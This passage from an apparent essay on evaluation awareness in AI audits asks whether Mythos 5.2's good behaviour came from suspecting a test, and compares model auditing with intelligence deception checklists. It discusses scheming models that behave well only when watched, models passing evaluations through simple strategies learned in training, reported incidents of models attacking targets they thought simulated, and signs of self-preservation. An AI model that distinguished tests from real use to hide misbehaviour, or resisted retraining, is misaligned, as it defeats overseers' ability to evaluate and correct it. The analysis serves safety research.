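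AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and an honest model might consider it and carry on as before. Anthropic has tried to measure the influence of such suspicions by examining models' internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

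A high rate of suspicion in tests is most worrying when the rate in real use is much lower. If a schemer suspected a test just as often during real work, it would have to behave well there too, at least until it found a reliable way to tell tests from real work.

A model's suspicion that its surroundings aren't real can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been falsely told that nothing around them was real. A model that attacks a target it believes is simulated may not be willing to attack one it knows is real. This mistake partly excuses the model, though it does not reduce the harm to the organisation it attacked.

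### Where the comparison with a human adversary fails

The checklists are based on the assumption that someone has decided to deceive. Saddam's officials, for example, had to choose what to hide from inspectors and what to tell them. But training could produce a misleading model without any such decision. If developers correct every fault they can see, the model may be left with only the faults they cannot see. One question in MOM is whether the deceiver can find out if its deception is working, but this model could mislead without that feedback, because training would already have favoured whatever passed the tests.

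In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that a misaligned model would pass all of Anthropic's evaluations by using relatively simple strategies, if it settled on them in training before anyone noticed. He still believed, on the evidence he had, that Mythos was about as well aligned as Anthropic thought.

MOM's question about the consequences of being caught is also hard to apply. An Iraqi leader caught with weapons could expect an invasion, while a model caught scheming would probably be retrained or replaced. That prospect would deter the model only if it cared about keeping its goals or continuing to run. Experiments have found signs of self-preservation in some models and very little in others.

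Other differences favour the investigator. Anthropic can examine a model's internal activity and rerun the model with one fact changed, and the CIA could do neither with Nosenko. EVE includes a check for expected evidence that is missing, and a developer can often produce that evidence. Anthropic could run the same audit with and without the clues that reveal it is a test, and publish the difference in behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaved equally well when it took the task to be real, the 96% would matter much less.
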